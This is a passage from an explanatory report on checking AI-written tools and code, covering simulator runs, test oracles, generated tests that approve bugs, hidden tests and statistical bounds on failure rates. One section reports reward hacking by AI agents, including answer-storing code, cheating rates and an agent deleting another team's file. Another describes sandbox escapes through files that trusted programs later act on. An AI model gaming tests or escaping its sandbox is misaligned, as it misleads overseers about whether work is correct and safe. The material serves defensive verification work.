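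A clean run was a much better sign of a correct script on some tasks than on others. For aluminium, 58 of the 61 scripts that ran were correct, so a trial run was nearly enough of a check. For the impact, only 1 of the 11 scripts that ran was correct. When a model usually gets a task right, most of its remaining mistakes may be ones that crash the script, but on a hard task many scripts run and are still wrong.

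The mistakes in the impact scripts included a gap of the wrong width between projectile and target, a reversed layout and a missing target. Models also often wrote the projectile's speed as 2000, which is correct in metres per second, but LAMMPS read it in ångströms per picosecond, making the projectile a hundred times too fast. A parser would not catch this error, because 2000 is as syntactically valid as the correct value, 20.

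Holbrook and colleagues then packaged the automatic stages as a skill that a model could use while writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote one script per task, and an expert judged five of the six correct. In the sixth, Sonnet multiplied the dimensions by the crystal's spacing one time too many, which made the simulated block 3.3 times too large in each direction and about 36 times too large in volume. The script still passed every automatic stage, so someone had to look at a picture of the system or at its physical properties to find the mistake.

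Expert review doesn't scale to thousands of scripts. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) automates the check for mechanical simulations by running each generated simulation and an expert's version with the same randomly chosen parameters, then comparing the two. The best language model succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks with rigid parts. An expert still had to write a reference version for every kind of task.

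### Robot programs on a virtual controller

Holbrook's team mostly used trial runs to accept or reject scripts. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such runs to repair programs. The programs were written in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots, and ran in ABB's RobotStudio simulator. Its virtual controller reproduces the behaviour of a real robot's controller.

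The model wrote each program using ABB's manual and 106 tested examples from a vehicle manufacturer. Software checked that the program was complete, and a further review compared it with the user's request. The workflow then uploaded and ran the program. If it failed, the model revised it using the error log, joint angles, electrical signals and object positions.

All 21 programs the researchers logged passed the completeness check. The review before simulation flagged 4 of the 10 programs it covered for faults such as a missing tool or an unsafe movement. Other faults appeared only when the programs ran.

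In one task, a suction gripper placed boxes on a pallet. The program released each box with the gripper tip 40 mm above where the top of a 100 mm high box would be. With a 200 mm box, the tip was 60 mm inside the box at that point, and the box stayed attached to the gripper. The program was valid and the robot could reach every position. The workflow found the fault by checking whether the box had stopped moving with the gripper and was resting near its intended place. Increasing the 40 mm offset to 140 mm fixed the fault.

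The error log was more useful in a second task, in which the robot stacked 14 boxes in a pyramid. The model read the boxes' dimensions from the simulator, and its program for the low boxes worked on the first attempt. For the tall boxes, on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because the robot couldn't reach some of the positions. The third placed six boxes before the controller reported that a wrist joint had gone out of range. Each movement was fine on its own, but repeating the cycle had moved the arm into a bad posture. The final program returned the arm to a neutral posture between cycles and placed all 14 boxes.

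The evidence comes from a few tasks in one simulated workspace. People set up the workspace and its tools beforehand and confirmed the final results. None of the programs ran on a physical robot.

### How closely simulators match reality

In tests, programs that passed in simulation often worked on physical robots too, but not always. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), generated programs completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the real robot. Such comparisons are rare, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that most results for agents that write robot code come from simulation alone.

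*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared several robot controllers, most of them neural networks rather than scripts, in simulation and on a real arm. Every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 paired trials the simulated robot succeeded and the real one failed, while the reverse happened in 10. One controller put an object in a bin in all 9 simulated trials but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily when the robot touched it.

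Simulators can also underestimate success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real ones. Both studies found that simulation was better at comparing controllers than at predicting how often each would succeed. For a tool library, this suggests using a simulator to choose between two versions of a tool, then running a few supervised trials on the real machine to decide whether the better one is good enough.

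Simulators of online services have similar gaps. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) reports tests of banking software against an emulator of Amazon's cloud. The emulator imitates the services' replies but not their delays or their refusals when too many requests arrive. A tool that passes tests there could still fail when the real services are slow or refuse requests.

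A simulator can also share the tool's mistakes. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) examined restaurant software that takes card payments through a company called Finix. The software's tests used an emulator of Finix that the same author had built with the same family of AI models. When a request arrives twice, Finix rejects the second one and includes the original payment's number in its reply. The software looked for that number in one particular field, and the emulator always put it there.

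The software's procedure for recovering from duplicate requests worked in the emulator, but a single experiment with Finix's own test system showed that the real service could never trigger it, because the real reply lacks the field the procedure relies on. If an author model writes both a tool and the simulator that tests it, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the tool works. Even a few replies from the real service can reveal errors that the tool and simulator share.

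Recorded replies can also be used to test the simulator itself. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested its simulator against 50 real interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them failures. For each interaction, the researchers restored the app's earlier state, sent the same request to the simulator and compared its reply with the recorded one. A simulator written from the documentation alone did much worse, partly because it gave generic error messages instead of Lark's own.

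Another option is to build the simulator from recordings of real replies. In *Firefly* (2026), 78.9% of the replies that reached an agent were exact copies of real ones. These copies can't contain invented details, but they may be out of date, and they exist only for requests that someone has already made.

### When a model plays the service

A model can simulate responses that are missing from recordings of a service. In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) describes a payment service that declines charges above $100. A simulator built from recordings that contained no refusals approved a charge of $100.01. Zhang instead had Claude Sonnet read the service's source code and then answer each request as it arrived.

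In 110 test scenarios, the model's replies matched the real service's in every value that mattered to the caller 93% of the time, compared with 18% when the model didn't have the source code. Methods based on recordings scored at most 1%, but they were at a disadvantage because most of the recordings lacked the contents of the replies. A method that did receive real replies scored 7%.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) also checked the state behind the replies and found much worse results. They gave seven models a tool's code, the current contents of its database and a call to the tool, and asked them to predict both the reply and the changes to the database. The models got the database right in 99 to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10 to 23% when it changed something, or 19 to 25% with extended reasoning.

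Among the failures on calls that changed at least three items, four of the models had still predicted exactly the right reply in 50 to 64% of cases. Suppose a tool cancels an order and then checks the stock. A simulated service might confirm the cancellation without returning the goods to stock, and the tool would appear to be at fault when it checked. An error in the simulated data can also hide an error in the tool.

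The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the gap between 93% and 23%. Zhang compared only what the caller sees. *EnvSimBench* required the whole database to match, including times taken from the computer's clock, which a model can't determine. In one example, the right answer included the exact time a task was completed. But some errors contradicted the prompt. In the same example, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the request because the task was "already completed", although the database in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

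A model that imitates a service can be useful for checking how a tool handles unusual replies, such as a declined card, but it is a poor substitute for the service when the tool makes a series of changes to stored data. If the service's source code is available and can run in a sandbox, running it is better than having a model imitate the service.

### Predicting a run without making one

Models have become fairly good at predicting short runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested them on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, without letting them run any code. Each program came with two inputs, one of which led to a longer run. In one example, a loop ran 5 times with one input and 1,002 times with the other. The models had to predict the output for both inputs and the values of certain variables during and after a loop in the longer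 run.

| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values during loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

All the models except the one in the last row reasoned at length before answering. Even so, they had trouble with long runs and with a complicated routine from a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about that routine correctly, and every other model got all of them wrong. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary computer can run most of these programs faster than a model can read them, and it gives the exact answer.

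*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked models whether programs had faults such as never finishing. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models still did well when the program was sound but rarely noticed when it wasn't. A model that approves nearly every program will be right about the sound ones, but its approval is almost no evidence that a particular program is sound. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), openly available coding models also became much less accurate on longer programs at predicting whether a run would succeed or stop with an error.

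Prediction is still useful when a run is impossible or would take a lot of resources, and it can help the checker choose inputs likely to cause a crash. It shouldn't replace a run the checker could make.

### What a clean run leaves open

A run tests only the path the code takes. A tool with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million, and one run covers one of them. Running `unpack_archive` on an ordinary archive doesn't show what it does with a file name that leads outside the folder. Malicious code may also be written to act harmlessly when it detects a sandbox.

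Even when the dangerous code does run, the sandbox can hide the damage. Suppose the checker has `unpack_archive` put its files in `/work/out`, and the archive contains a file named `../notes.txt`. The function writes that file to `/work`, overwriting the copied `notes.txt`. It raises no error and returns the correct count. In real use, the same call would destroy the original notes. The sandbox protects them, but the run counts as a pass unless something records which files changed.

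The files that a run leaves behind can also cause harm later. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes research in which an agent's code stayed within the sandbox's limits and wrote only permitted files. Trusted programs outside then read those files and acted on them, with access that the sandbox had denied to the agent. Isolating the running code more strictly doesn't solve this problem, because the files leave the sandbox by a permitted route.

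The risk is greatest when the sandbox shares a working folder with the rest of the computer. Docker's sandboxes for agents do this by default, and changes appear outside the sandbox immediately. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that the changed files can include build files and editor settings, and advises users to review them as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. For a trial run, it is safer to give the tool a copy of the folder, copy out only the output files listed in its specification, and delete everything else.

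## Comparing outputs with what they should be

A trial run produces an output but doesn't show whether that output is right. The faulty `mean_delay` returned 30 minutes, which looked plausible, and only someone who worked out the average separately would find that it should be 20.

An *oracle* is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right. It can be a known answer (as in the solved examples in Cai's pipeline), a rule that every right output must follow, or a reference program that does the same job. Software testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. It is hard to avoid in tool libraries because people mostly want tools for questions they can't already answer.

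In most automatic tests, the oracle is an expected answer that someone wrote in advance. The test runs the function on an input and compares the output with that answer. The model that writes a tool often writes its tests too, and it can put the same misunderstanding into both.

### Triggering and detecting a fault

A test can miss a fault because it uses an input for which the faulty code happens to give the right answer. It can also use a revealing input but have the wrong expected answer. Both happen in this table, which is for the version of `mean_delay` that divides by one less than the number of deliveries:

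| Delays | Correct output | Actual output | Expected answer in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes, fault not triggered |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | Passes, fault triggered but not detected |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | Fails, fault detected |

A test triggers a fault if the program's output for that input differs from the correct output. It detects the fault if it also reports the output as wrong. A vague expected answer can prevent detection. For example, a test that only requires a positive number would accept an incorrect output of 30.

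### How many faults generated tests detect

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured whether tests trigger and detect faults when models write both the code and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. Each task had its original description and one with a deliberate defect, such as a missing detail, which made faults more likely. Every model wrote ten programs per description, for a total of 233,300.

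The benchmarks came with reference programs, so the researchers could run each generated program and its reference on the same inputs. They counted a program as faulty if any output differed, and found 73,785 faulty programs, or 32% of the total.

Easy faults are little use for comparing tests because almost any test exposes them. The researchers therefore dropped a program if more than a quarter of the available tests triggered its fault. From the rest, they kept only the hardest fault for each combination of task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

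A model then wrote new tests for these programs, and the researchers selected small sets of those tests using three common measures of thoroughness. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`. Mutation testing makes small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many changed versions give a different result on at least one test.

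On average, the test sets chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen by mutation testing 32.2%. Each kind detected only about 1 to 2%. Even the full set of tests detected no more than 8% on any of the four benchmarks. The inputs often triggered a fault, but the expected answers were wrong or too vague to detect it.

These figures are lower than a tool library should expect because the researchers selected hard faults. They had removed 43,272 of the 73,785 faulty programs as too easy, and a library that tests every new tool would catch many faults of that kind. Some of the remaining "faults" may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. However, the researchers selected faults that tests rarely triggered, and this doesn't explain why so few of the triggered faults were detected.

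One possible reason is that the model could see the faulty code when it wrote the expected answers. To test this, Hamidi and colleagues kept the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code, and had a model write new expected answers from the task description. For the sets chosen by mutation testing, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, it rose from 1.0% to 28.6%, for GPT-5 mini's programs on one benchmark.

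Detection didn't change for the sets chosen by coverage. The paper's explanation is that only the expected answers were new, but the same was true of the sets that improved, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment also started from inputs already known to trigger the fault, and nobody has such a list for a new tool.

### Tests that approve the fault

A model that can see the code can work out an expected answer by following it. For the faulty `mean_delay`, it would add 10, 20 and 30, divide by 2 and write down 30. The test will then pass, because its expected answer came from the code being tested.

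*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how often this happens with real bugs. The researchers collected 318 methods from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy version and the developers' fixed version. Eleven models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote tests for the methods, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

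A test counted as misguided if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, because it treated the bug as correct behaviour. An effective test failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
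| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after a search for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Models wrote about eight times as many misguided tests when shown the buggy code as when shown the fixed code, and about a third as many effective ones. In one case, a Java method was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their characters, but the buggy version reported that "abc" in one text type differed from "abc" in another. A model that saw this code wrote a test that expected "not equal".

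Using a more capable model does not by itself prevent misguided tests. Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72. They may have followed the code more accurately, including its mistakes.

The last three rows of the table give results for a partial remedy. The researchers had each model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description. This helped only when they also removed the code. When the code was still visible, asking a model to look for bugs and then write tests left the share of misguided tests at 3.85%.

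A description based on faulty code can repeat the fault. Two people read the descriptions that two of the models had written after searching for mistakes. Of 318 descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 repeated the bug and 198 described the correct behaviour. The numbers for Qwen3-Coder-Plus were 66 and 151. In a tool library, giving the test writer the original request, which predates the code, can often avoid this risk.

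Failed tests also need checking. When the models saw buggy code, 16.4% of their tests failed on both the buggy and the correct versions, because the expected answer matched neither output. For every test that found the bug, more than five others failed because of a wrong expected answer. A pipeline that lets the author model revise failing tests until they pass, as Cai's did, can easily throw out the tests that found bugs along with the wrong ones.

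### Inputs that generated tests leave out

Most tests in the Java experiment neither detected the bug nor required the buggy behavior in order to pass. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so they didn't test the behavior that differed between the two versions.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what generated tests tend to skip. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, each wrote tests for 895 complicated Java functions using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 test files, 72.1% were usable, meaning they compiled, ran and passed on the original function.

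The usable tests nearly always covered both values of a yes-or-no input. They covered empty inputs, such as a text with no characters or a list with no items, in only 38.8% of the cases where these were possible. The equivalent figures were 34.8% for missing values (null) and 23.8% for negative numbers.

The tests also rarely covered what a function does when something goes wrong. When the researchers deleted the code inside error-handling blocks, the tests detected the deletion in only 10.0% of cases. The tests detected 31.2% of the deletions in default branches, which handle any value not listed in the code.

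Some of the omissions may be harmless, since a negative number makes no sense for many functions. The researchers also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs from the test code, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher. But the tests neglected negative and empty inputs in simple functions too, so complicated code doesn't fully explain the omissions.

The choice of prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.4's tests covered 33% of the possible null inputs when it wrote them directly, and 66% when it first planned what to test. Its coverage of negative inputs rose from 43% to 62% after it was also shown which deliberate changes to the code its tests had missed.

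A library can therefore give every test writer a list of inputs to consider, such as empty, missing, zero, negative and repeated values, and lists with only one item. For the faulty `mean_delay`, a list with one delivery exposes the mistake. The function divides by zero and crashes, so the test doesn't need an expected answer.

Expected answers can also be too loose when a tool returns something complicated. Shi and colleagues changed the functions' return values and found that the tests caught about 84% of the changes. When they kept the returned object but replaced its contents with default values, the tests caught only 53 of 163 of these changes. Many tests checked that an object came back without checking what was in it.

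### When the test writer already knows the bug

One comparison seems to contradict all this. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared generated tests with existing human-written tests on 29 real bugs from Python projects. The generated tests detected 20 of the bugs (69.0%), and the human-written tests detected 5 (17.2%).

The difference comes from what the test writers knew. The researchers gave the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, information about each bug, including a description and the lines developers had changed to fix it. The people had written their tests earlier or without knowing about the bug. So the model had to turn a known bug into a test, while the human tests could detect the bug only if someone had happened to choose the right input. Even with this help, the model failed on 9 of the 29.

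One of the functions reads the times at which subtitles should appear in a video. It should turn ".5s" into half a second, but it returned no value because it required a digit before the decimal point. The human test covered ordinary times such as "3.5" and "7s", while the model's tests included ".5s".

This result supports a different use of generated tests. When someone finds a fault in an approved tool, a model can write a test from the report and the fix, and the library can run that test on every later version. A model can't write this kind of test for a new tool, because nobody has described the bug yet.

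The study also adds to the evidence against relying on coverage. Across all 52 tasks, including some without a known bug, the human tests ran 84.8% of the lines and the generated tests ran 88.5%.

### Tools that passed their own tests

A *hidden test* is one that the author model could not see when it wrote the code. *EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) used hidden tests to assess tools that agents had made and stored for later tasks.

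The benchmark has 99 tasks in nine sessions. Five sessions use unusual data formats that models are unlikely to know from training, three involve numerical problems such as fitting curves, and one uses a simulated web service. Each session has 11 tasks:

- Three tasks use tools supplied at the start.
- Two need something new.
- Two are variations in which the agent could reuse a tool.
- One requires a combination of tools.
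- One checks that earlier abilities still work.
- Two use awkward inputs.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared four systems. ARISE writes Python functions and tests for them, runs the tests in a sandbox, and stores the functions that pass. One-Shot stores generated code without testing it. EvoSkill stores written advice instead of code, and No-Evolution uses only the supplied tools.

Each new tool received a quality score from 0 to 1, the average of four parts. Three measured how well the tool did on hidden tests, on inputs designed to break it and on other new inputs. The fourth rated the code itself, including its documentation and error handling. A separate score for library health combined six measures, including how often agents reused tools, how many tools were duplicates and whether earlier tasks still worked.

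| System | Model | Tasks completed | New tools | Library health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Evolution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7% | 0 | 41.4% |
| EvoSkill | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2% | 0 | 41.4% |
| One-Shot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.7% | 3 | 38.3% |
| ARISE | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6% | 22 | 51.7% |
| No-Evolution | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 0 | 40.1% |
| ARISE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.2% | 13 | 51.2% |

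ARISE's tools had passed its own tests before entering the library, but their average quality score was only 0.34 with Sonnet and 0.35 with Haiku. Correctness on the hidden tests was the weakest of the score's four parts, and the hidden tests caught defects that ARISE's own tests had missed.

Even 0.34 may overstate how well the tools work, because a tidy script that fails every functional check can still score 0.25 for its code. The three functional parts averaged between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on how much of the 0.34 came from tidiness.

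Kaliyev and Maryanskyy argue that counting completed tasks hides differences in the quality of tools, because ARISE completed the fewest tasks but had the healthiest library. They also found that Haiku's library had fewer tools than Sonnet's but was about as healthy. ARISE made no tools when simple rules judged whether its earlier work had succeeded, and started making them only when a model acted as judge, so deciding whether a new tool is needed also requires an oracle.

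Their most striking claim, that untested code is worse than no code, rests on One-Shot's library health of 38.3%, compared with 41.4% for the system that made no tools. One-Shot made only three tools, far too few to support a general conclusion.

The study used two models from one company and an approximate version of EvoSkill, and it did not test for statistical significance. Kaliyev also built ARISE, which got the top overall score, but that score gave library health more weight than completed tasks. The low quality scores are more convincing than ARISE's top overall score because they count against Kaliyev's own system.

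### Checking without a known answer

When nobody can supply the right answer, someone may still be able to name a property it must have. For example, an average can't be larger than the largest number in the list. The faulty `mean_delay` breaks this rule when it returns 30 for delays of 10 and 20. It also returns 30 for delays of 10, 20 and 30, which is wrong but doesn't break the rule, because the largest delay is 30.

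A property check works best on many inputs, because a single input may not trigger the fault. Libraries such as Hypothesis, for Python, generate hundreds of inputs and look for one that violates the property. This method, called property-based testing, needs no list of expected answers.

A simple property could have exposed one of the bugs in Zhao and colleagues' collection. A Java method placed text in a web page as a tooltip, the small label that appears under the mouse pointer, but didn't convert special characters, so a quotation mark in the text would end the label early. From a description of the buggy code, a model wrote three tests that accepted the buggy behavior and none that found the bug. A suitable property is that reading the label back from the page must give the original text, which would fail for any text containing a quotation mark.

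Another method runs the tool twice on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Testers call this metamorphic testing. This function works like the meeting tool from Cai's pipeline:

```python
def first_meeting(a, b, length):
    """Return the earliest hour when both people are free for length hours."""
    for start_a, end_a in a:
        for start_b, end_b in b:
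            start = max(start_a, start_b)
            end = min(end_a, end_b)
            if end - start >= length:
                return start
    return None
```

Suppose one person is free from 9 to 10 and from 13 to 15, and the other from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 16. Listing the same free times in a different order doesn't change when the two people can meet, so it shouldn't change the answer either:

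```python
ana = [(9, 10), (13, 15)]
ben = [(9, 12), (14, 16)]

first_meeting(ana, ben, 1)        # returns 9
first_meeting(ana[::-1], ben, 1)  # returns 14
```

The second call lists Ana's free times in reverse. Both calls finish without an error, and both people are free at 14, so a check for that would pass. The fault shows only when the checker compares the two answers. At least one must be wrong, and the checker can know this without knowing the earliest time.

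The choice of relation matters. Swapping the two people shouldn't change the answer either, but when both lists are in time order, the function returns 9 before and after the swap, so this check misses the fault.

Checking simple relations between outputs would also have exposed two of the real bugs described earlier. The subtitle function should give the same result for ".5s" and "0.5s", and converting a text to another type without changing its characters should not affect whether it equals another text.

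A tool can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. If `count_late` receives delays in minutes instead of hours, it can miscount, but its answer still doesn't depend on the order of the list, and the counts for two lists still add up to the count for the combined list. The function makes the same mistake every time, so comparing its outputs with each other doesn't reveal the mistake. Checking the tool still requires a few known answers and a reading of the specification. Comparing several independently written versions can also help if they don't share the mistake.

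Unlike expected answers, properties and relations can also be used to check real requests after the library has approved the tool. On every request, software around `first_meeting` could run it with the free times sorted and then reversed, and report an error if the answers differ. The extra run takes little time for a small function, but repeating a call is unsafe if the tool sends messages or changes stored data.

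### Tests that the author model can see

An author model that can see the tests can write code that passes them without doing the job. An extreme example is a function that stores the answers:

```python
def mean_delay(delays):
    answers = {(10, 20, 30): 20, (5, 15): 10}
    return answers.get(tuple(delays), 0)
```

This code passes a test with delays of 10, 20 and 30 and another with 5 and 15, but for any other list it returns 0 with no error. Models can write such code by accident, as when the programs in NVIDIA's experiment kept values from the original request, but models also do it deliberately. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task.

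*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work). This is a particular danger for a tool library, because author models may read stored tools as examples. If a tool was written only to pass its tests, the library should remove it from anything author models can read, not just mark it as rejected.

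Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test with results for 20 models, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

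These rates include many kinds of cheating, so they don't measure how often a model writes code to fit visible tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. But the rates vary enough to matter when choosing an author model, and even a low rate can mean many cases in a library with thousands of tools.

The usual defence is to have a person or a different model write hidden tests from the specification, without seeing the tool's code. This prevents the author model from storing the answers in the tool and keeps accidental bugs in the code out of the expected answers. A different model may still misread the specification in the same way as the author model, so it helps if a person confirms a few of the expected answers. When a hidden test fails, someone should check its expected answer against the specification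 before concluding that the tool is wrong.

The author model must not be able to access hidden tests, either in its prompt or anywhere else. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for when an agent solves a test task using information it wasn't meant to have. A checker should keep the tests and their answers outside any folder, project history or website that the author model can open, and run the tests in a separate sandbox after the tool is finished.

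The tests can also leak through repeated attempts. If the author model receives an error message each time a hidden test fails, each message reveals part of the test, and after several rounds the model may be able to write code that works only for those cases. The library can report only that the tool failed, or it can keep a second set of hidden tests, use it once for the final decision, and replace it if the tool fails.

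## How much error can remain after every test passes

A tool can pass every hidden test and still be wrong on inputs that no test used. Even when all the expected answers are right, a perfect score only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and with few tests that limit is very loose.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Suppose a tool has failure rate p, and each test uses a random input from those that occur in use. The tool passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians exclude a failure rate at 95% confidence if a tool with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The dividing line is the rate at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and solving for p gives:

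p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 200 | Above 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

A tool can pass all three validation samples in Cai's pipeline and still be wrong more often than it is right. A tool that fails on half of its inputs would pass three tests one time in eight.

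In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and kept those that passed three basic tests. About 32% of those programs then failed at least one of roughly 30 further tests, many of which used deliberately awkward inputs.

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes in a row. Few people will write 30,000 expected answers, so a target like this is realistic only when software can produce or check the answers, for instance with a slow but trustworthy reference program.

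The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the approved tools. The share of tools with perfect scores that have failure rates below the bound can be lower, because it also depends on how good the author model is. Suppose a model submits 1,000 tools, of which 100 are always right and 900 are wrong on 2% of inputs. After 200 tests each, all 100 correct tools pass, and so do about 16 of the faulty ones. Roughly one in seven approved tools then has a failure rate above the bound.

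### When the tests don't resemble real use

The calculation requires test inputs to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. Testers call these probabilities the operational profile, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires this kind of testing to match it.

The meeting function, which is reliable only if each person's free times are in order, shows how the bound can fail when later requests differ from the tests. Suppose someone tests the function on 30,000 requests from a calendar program that always lists times in order. It passes them all, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.01%. The library then connects a second calendar program, which lists times in the order people entered them. If a fifth of all requests come from that program and the function gets half of those wrong, its failure rate is 10%, a thousand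 times the bound.

Past requests are usually the best source of test inputs if the tool's future users will send similar ones. Tests with awkward inputs are still worth running, but they count towards n only if such inputs are as common in use as in the tests.

The tests must also be independent. Two hundred archives that differ only in their file dates are closer to one test than to 200. If the author model changes the tool after a failure, the count of passed tests goes back to zero, because the earlier passes came from testing a different program. The new version also needs fresh inputs.

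### Forty-eight programs that passed 200 tests

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities independently wrote the same program. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents instead of students.

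The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on radar positions on a flat map and a list of settings. It checks 15 geometric conditions and combines the results. Ron and colleagues gave the agents the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers. They used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked each for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in total.

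The oracle was a reference program that the researchers wrote and tested themselves. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from the oracle's.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. The 21 rejected attempts mostly had obvious problems:

| Reason for rejection | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't produce the required program | 12 |
| The program crashed immediately | 5 |
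| The program gave a wrong output on at least one test | 4 |

When the researchers ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs, 27 made no mistakes, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex agent. The other 21 each gave at least one wrong answer. The acceptance tests had therefore caught only 4 of the 25 programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

The worst accepted program failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, or about 1.05%. Its chance of passing 200 random tests was (1 − 0.010469)²⁰⁰, or about 12%. This agrees with the bound, since 200 passes rule out only failure rates above 1.5%.

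The remaining 20 faulty programs failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs each, so 200 tests had little chance of exposing them. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million passes 200 tests 92% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would require about 7,500 tests.

The researchers drew the million inputs uniformly from the range of possible values. Real radar readings would follow a different pattern, so these failure rates could be much higher or lower in practice. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language.

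### Voting among independent versions

A checker that has several programs for the same job can compare their answers without knowing the correct answer. N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, runs several independently written versions on every input and accepts the majority's answer. With three versions, the majority can be wrong only if at least two fail on the same input.

Suppose each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others. Any two versions fail together on p² of inputs. Three versions form three pairs, so the vote fails on about 3p² of inputs. If each version is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, the vote is wrong on about 3 in a million, an error rate over 300 times lower.

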